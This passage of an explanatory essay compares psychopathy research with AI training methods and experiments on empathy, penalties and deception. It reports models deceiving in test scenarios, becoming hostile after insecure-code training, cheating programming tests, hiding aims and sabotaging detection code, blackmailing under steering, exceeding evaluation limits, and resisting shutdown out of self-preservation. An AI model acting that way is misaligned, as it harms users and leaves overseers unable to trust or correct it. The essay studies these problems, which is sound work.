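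If he is right, the post's first requirement is partly a consequence of having social rewards, and engineers should concentrate on what an agent finds good or bad. The experiments don't yet show that he is right. Few researchers have estimated α and ρ separately in offenders, and low sensitivity to losses doesn't easily explain why a pause seemed to help in Newman's card game.

### Giving a machine something to lose

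In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and others argued that machines that only recognize emotions and act out a response would tend toward sociopathic behavior. They think AI needs something more basic than a better reward function, and proposed giving artificial agents a vulnerability of their own as a foundation for empathy.

An earlier paper by Kingson Man and Damasio (2019) outlined how such a machine could work. According to Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, the machine would treat certain internal variables as its "health" and try to keep them in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. A household robot's health score, for example, might fall both when its motors overheat and when it hurts someone. Damasio says that an empathic AI must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring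 to itself".

The second part of this design matters more than the first. A robot that protects only its own motors is selfish, and Decety's results suggest that the ability to feel pain doesn't guarantee concern for others. If engineers can make a person's injury lower the robot's health score, they could instead penalize the injury directly, without giving the robot any health to protect.

The vulnerability might still help if Marsh is right that people recognize fear partly by feeling a trace of it, because a machine with states of its own might then understand human distress better. Nobody has shown that this works for machines. It would also create a risk, because a system that tries to preserve itself has a reason to resist being switched off.

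The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi has considered whether penalties could control AI agents that are amoral but rational. Such an agent might obey the law because the penalty for breaking it is too high, just as a selfish driver slows down near a speed camera. This requires no concern for others, but it has the same weakness as punishing the truck-snatching agent, because the driver speeds up again after the camera. Crable similarly warns that threatening an AI system with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection.

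### Why an AI isn't a psychopath

Crable goes further and says that AI agents may be sociopathic by nature, since they feel nothing for others. But a toaster also feels nothing for others, so this lack isn't enough to make something a sociopath. Psychopathy also includes lying, grandiosity and proneness to boredom, and there is no particular reason to expect a system to develop those because it lacks sympathy. Byrnes attributes the impulsiveness of sociopaths to their unusually low arousal, which he doesn't think generalizes to minds without social rewards.

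Some signals seem to be weak in people with psychopathy, but they still get hungry, feel pain and usually want to stay out of prison. Their responses to others' distress differ less from other people's than the word "psychopath" suggests, and in some experiments these responses became stronger when researchers asked them to empathize. A reinforcement learning agent without social rewards has no such signal to strengthen. Psychologists have never studied a person who completely lacked these signals from birth, so research on prisoners can't show how that agent would behave.

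The difference also affects the remedy. Dadds could tell a callous boy to look at people's eyes because the boy's brain already had some way of responding to what he saw. Telling an AI agent to watch people's faces would give it more information, but it would use that information to pursue whatever its reward function scored. Its engineers would have to decide what counts as distress, how to measure it and how much to weigh it against the agent's other goals.

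Unlike parents, engineers can also train copies of the same system with different reward functions and see which copies hurt people to get what they want. Parents can't choose how unpleasant their son finds crying, or raise him again from birth if the first attempt goes badly.

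## Training experiments with AI systems

No large-scale experiment has compared how copies of one AI system treat people after training with different reward functions, but researchers have tested parts of that experiment. Some trained language models on penalties alone, and others gave small agents a stake in what happened to someone else. A third group found that bad conduct learned in one task often spreads to other tasks.

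### What a penalty does in training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement, they often have it answer the same question several times. A scorer, such as a program that checks math answers, gives each answer a reward. In a widely used method from the company DeepSeek, the training software calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. *OR Else* (2026) explains that the advantage is positive for answers that score above the average and negative for those below it. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

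Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.5, so right answers have an advantage (reward minus average) of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. If the developers instead punish wrong answers, giving 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average is −0.5 and the advantages are unchanged, so the model learns exactly the same thing.

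This kind of training therefore has no separate system for punishment, unlike people in Fowles's account. The advantage is much like the prediction error in the learning formula, except that the group's average replaces the expected outcome.

The standard method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5 under both scoring rules, so the advantages become +1 and −1. This step would also cancel low sensitivity, a possible cause of punishment insensitivity in people. If every reward counted for 30% of its value, a right answer would earn 0.3 and a wrong one 0. The average and the standard deviation would both be 0.15, so the advantages would still be +1 and −1.

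A penalty can still be too small relative to the rest of the model's score. Suppose a sales agent earns 1 point for closing a sale and loses 0.3 for deceiving the customer. In two of four attempts it deceives the customer and makes the sale, and in the other two it is honest and makes no sale. The deceptive attempts each earn 0.7 and the honest ones earn 0. The average is 0.35, so the deceptive attempts have an advantage of +0.35 before any division. Training therefore makes deception more likely, even though the scorer detected it every time. With a penalty of 2, the deceptive attempts would score −1, and training would make them less likely.

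*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt. If all four attempts deceive the customer and score the same, each equals the average, so the advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the penalties. If none of the attempts is deceptive, the penalty never applies, and the model could still deceive someone in a situation that training didn't include. If the scorer doesn't check for deception, a dishonest sale scores as high as an honest one.

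By contrast, when a boy takes a girl's truck by force, she cries whether or not any adult thought to discourage hitting. A language model has read a great deal about deception before this stage of training, so it already knows about the harm, but the scores add nothing to that knowledge.

### Learning from penalties alone

Most training mixes rewards and penalties, which makes it hard to see what each contributes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated them in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each, scoring right answers +1 and wrong answers −1. One copy of the model learned only from its wrong answers and another only from its right ones. The researchers had to turn off the step that subtracts the average score, because when every remaining score is −1,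 it would reduce them all to zero.

They then tested the copies on new problems from the same collection.

| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both, with DeepSeek's method | 76.3% | 95.5% |

The copy of the model trained only with penalties did nearly as well on a single attempt as the copy trained with both penalties and rewards. It also kept the original model's ability to find a right answer over repeated attempts, while the copy trained only with rewards lost some of that ability.

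Rewards and penalties enter training as a single number, but they affect the other possible answers differently. When a penalty makes a wrong answer less likely, the alternatives gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and an absurd one 3% of the time, penalizing a different wrong answer raises the right answer's probability ten times as much as the absurd one's. Rewarding a right answer makes every other answer less likely, including other good solutions to the problem.

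Language models evidently learn well from penalties, at least in math, so they don't share the difficulty that many experiments report in psychopathy. The result provides little evidence about kindness, though, because a program can check a sum but can't reliably check whether a reply was considerate. The training also included nothing that represented another person's distress, since nobody suffers when a model gets a sum wrong.

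The penalties also worked because the model already assigned the right answers a fairly high probability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training refines a model's existing knowledge rather than introducing entirely new behavior. A penalty for a cruel reply would push a model toward the other replies it was already likely to write. Those might be subtler insults, or kind replies if the model had learned kindness from human text.

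Penalty-only training has limits even in math. The researchers tested it only on Qwen models, which are known for strong reasoning, and performance fell when they continued it for hundreds of steps. Keeping the rewards at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline.

### A robot that trades places with a cat

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early attempt to give an agent a signal about others. A simulated robot shares a small grid with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 point for each step it keeps working, up to 500 steps. If the two collide, their positions determine which one is injured. An injury to the robot ends the game, while an injured cat leaves the grid. The cat is the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot benefits from injuring it.

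In each situation, the robot estimates how many points it will earn. The program also swaps the robot and the cat on the grid, and the robot estimates how many points it would earn in the cat's place. The robot then acts on a weighted average of the two estimates.

Suppose running into the cat is worth 400 points from the robot's position and 0 from the cat's, while going around it is worth 380 from either position. A completely selfish robot runs into the cat. A robot that weighs both positions equally values the collision at an average of 200 points, so it goes around.

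In the experiment, less selfish robots injured the cat less often, though they learned more slowly and survived less well. An ordinary robot that lost 100 points for each injury also injured the cat less often. A direct penalty was therefore enough in this game, and the swap would help mainly with harms that designers do not foresee.

In a second game, the robot and a simulated human collected batteries, each worth a little less than the one before. The robot shared most evenly when it gave both positions equal weight. When it gave its own position a quarter of the weight, it took fewer batteries than the human.

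The robot's concern for the cat depends on its own vulnerability. It can learn that collisions are bad only because they can end its own game, so a robot that nothing could damage would not learn to treat the cat's position as bad. This partly supports Damasio's proposal that machines need something to lose. But a robot that judges others by its own needs will misjudge those with different needs. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that likes being plugged into a wall, which a cat would not.

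This also differs from the learning Blair describes, because the robot never responds to a cry or a frightened face. The researchers programmed the swap by hand and told the robot where the cat was even when it was out of sight. They left open whether an agent could learn on its own to take another's position, or learn from how the other reacts.

### Concern for a partner's payoff

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tried to separate predicting another agent from caring about it. Their agents used active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers while keeping its beliefs accurate. The agents repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.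 If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Each agent has a weight, λ (lambda), for its partner's points:

value of a choice = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

The table shows what each choice is worth to a selfish agent and to one with a λ of 0.6.

| What the partner does | Selfish agent (λ = 0) | Concerned agent (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperate 3, defect 5 | Cooperate 3, defect 2 |
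| Defects | Cooperate 0, defect 1 | Cooperate 3, defect 1 |

The selfish agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, and the concerned agent does better by cooperating. In 25 runs of 100 rounds, two selfish agents paired together never both cooperated. They still never did when given a better way to learn about their partners. In pairs of concerned agents with the same learning ability, both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

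This looks like the difference between a prisoner who can name a frightened expression and one who also minds causing it. But the design almost guaranteed the result, because the partner's points drop out of the sum when λ is 0. The agents in this comparison also looked only one round ahead, so they couldn't consider that defecting now might lead to less cooperation later.

Foresight did matter in another test, where an agent with a λ of 0.3 faced a partner that copied its previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it looked one round ahead and about 95% when it looked two rounds ahead. Foresight can therefore support cooperation with a partner that retaliates, at least in an agent that already has some concern.

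When the concerned agents met selfish ones, they kept cooperating while their partners defected, and ended up almost 5 points behind in every round, close to the largest gap possible. They could learn that a partner was selfish, but because λ was fixed at 0.6, cooperating was still worth 3 to them and defecting only 1. A person in their position could stop lending money to a brother while still caring about him.

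Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, so the experiment can't show how training might lead an agent to care about others. The agents also knew exactly how many points each outcome gave their partners. Outside such a game, an AI system would have to infer from a person's words or face how much something had hurt them.

### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

A team at the company AE Studio has tried to reduce deception in language models with an idea that comes partly from research on psychopathy. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites Decety's study of prisoners and a later study by Marsh's group. In both, brain responses to one's own pain and to someone else's were less similar in people with psychopathic traits. The team reasoned that a model might deceive others less if it processed itself and others more similarly.

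The experiment used pairs of sentences that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model is told that it wants to steal an object and is asked which room it would suggest to itself. In the other, it is told that Bob wants to steal the object and is asked which room it would suggest to Bob. Training then reduced the difference between the model's internal activity for the two sentences. The training included no honest answers for the model to copy and no penalty for lying.

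In the test scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob, and both want to steal the more expensive of two objects. Only the model knows which room each object is in. Bob asks where the expensive one is, and sending him to the wrong room counts as deception.

| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive when told to be honest | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
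| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

These are large effects, and by March 2025 the team was promoting the method as working at scale. The figures depend on the details of the test, though. For Mistral, the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a drop in deception from 95.2% to 15.9%. The effect also didn't always carry over to new situations. In a story about a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived its rival 99.7% of the time.

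The training may come close to giving the model the answer. A thief suggesting a room to himself would name the one with the expensive object. A model that treats the question about Bob in the same way will also name that room, and the researchers will count its answer as honest. The trained models could still nearly always say where Bob believed an object was, so they hadn't simply confused themselves with Bob. But Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method only with the untrained model and with an instruction to be honest. Training on honest answers, or on unrelated pairs of sentences, might have worked equally well.

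This test is also an odd measure of empathy, because the honest answer helps a burglar and the owner of the house doesn't appear in the scenario.

A second experiment used two simulated agents. The blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, while the red agent didn't know and tended to follow the blue one. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark. They then made the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was in sight more similar to its activity when the red agent was out of sight. Afterward, the blue agent behaved more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded.

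In effect, though, the blue agent learned to act as if the red one weren't there. Ignoring others makes it hard for an agent to trick them, but also keeps it from comforting them or stepping out of their way. This is closer to the inattention to others that Newman describes in psychopathy than to empathy.

Similar overlap can apparently develop without such direct training. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (Wyrick, 2025) reports that small networks trained on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad developed patterns that represented both the self and the other. Wyrick thinks these patterns supported cooperation. In the game, energy loss stood for distress, so the networks still didn't have to recognize distress from behavior.

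### When bad conduct spreads

Training a model on one kind of act often changes how it acts in other ways too. Without this effect, developers could never score enough acts. The clearest evidence for it so far concerns bad conduct.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions, so the model hadn't become hostile in general.

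In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the hostile answers did not appear, so the code alone does not explain them. One explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of person secretly sabotages a customer's program, and training made it act more like that person. If so, the human influence that gives some people hope about language models can also make them behave worse.

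Betley's model learned by copying examples. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported a similar effect in a model trained with rewards. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit before the tests could fail. Then they trained it on real programming tasks in which these tricks earned full marks. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with people who had harmful aims and reasoning about how to hide harmful aims of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

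Ordinary conversational safety training only partly helped. The model behaved well in similar conversations afterward but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted more independently. Preventing the cheating worked, and so did more varied safety training.

The most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated in nearly every task, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Similarly, a child who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually become a liar, perhaps because the other players have agreed to bluffing. The learning formula can't explain the drop in the model's other misconduct, since the act and the reward were the same with and without permission. What a language model learns from an act seems to depend on what the act implies about the person doing it, as well as on the reward.

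Neither experiment tested the more hopeful possibility that training a model to be considerate in a few situations would make it considerate in the rest. The effect of permission suggests that developers who try this should consider what reasons the model appears to have for being kind in the training examples, as well as how often it is kind.

OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had gone beyond the limits of an evaluation to pursue its goal. An agent that learns normally would do the same if its training had never penalized that behavior, so this doesn't show that the agents were insensitive to punishment.

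### Whether representing distress is enough

A model has to detect that someone is upset before it can respond to their distress. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that they had found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the patterns that accompanied each one. The patterns also appeared in ordinary conversations. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for fear grew stronger as the stated dose rose toward a dangerous level.

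The researchers then strengthened some of the patterns artificially. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional test and to cheat on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm made both less likely. The patterns therefore influence what the model does as well as how it writes about emotions, though the researchers did not claim that the model feels anything.

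These tests don't yet show that representing another person's distress makes a model want to relieve it. The desperation in them was that of the character the model was playing, and it made the model treat other people worse. Strengthening the patterns for kind emotions, such as love, also had mixed effects. It made the model more likely to flatter users, which may please them without helping them.

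Berg and Lulla's callous model could still identify what people felt, so representing distress may not be enough to stop a model from causing it. Researchers could test this directly by adapting Lengersdorff's shock task. They would let a model earn points by choosing an option that upsets someone, then strengthen or weaken its internal representation of that person's distress. If the model gave up more points when the representation was stronger, the representation would be helping to deter harm, as Blair proposes a victim's crying does. If the model only wrote more sympathetically while making the same choices, it would resemble a person who expresses sympathy but keeps causing harm.

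People also keep learning from such signals all their lives, whereas most language models don't change their internal connections while they talk to users. A model can adjust within a conversation when someone objects, but it normally keeps nothing afterward unless developers use the conversation in later training or give the model a separate memory. The table compares the main human signals with their closest equivalents in AI training.

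| Human signal | Nearest counterpart in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain or loss | A low score, or a score below the group's average | In Zhu and colleagues' study, penalties alone raised math accuracy from 63.2% to 75.7% |
| Another person's distress | Usually none, unless the score includes it. Experimental versions swap positions or add a partner's points | Bussmann and colleagues' robot injured the cat less often, and Albarracin and colleagues' agents cooperated, but only in simple games |
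| Disapproval | Low ratings from people or other models in preference training | In Anthropic's 2025 study, safety training improved conversations more than independent work |
| Changed consequences | New scores in later training, or new information during a task | Albarracin and colleagues' agents could learn that a partner was selfish but kept cooperating, because their concern was fixed |
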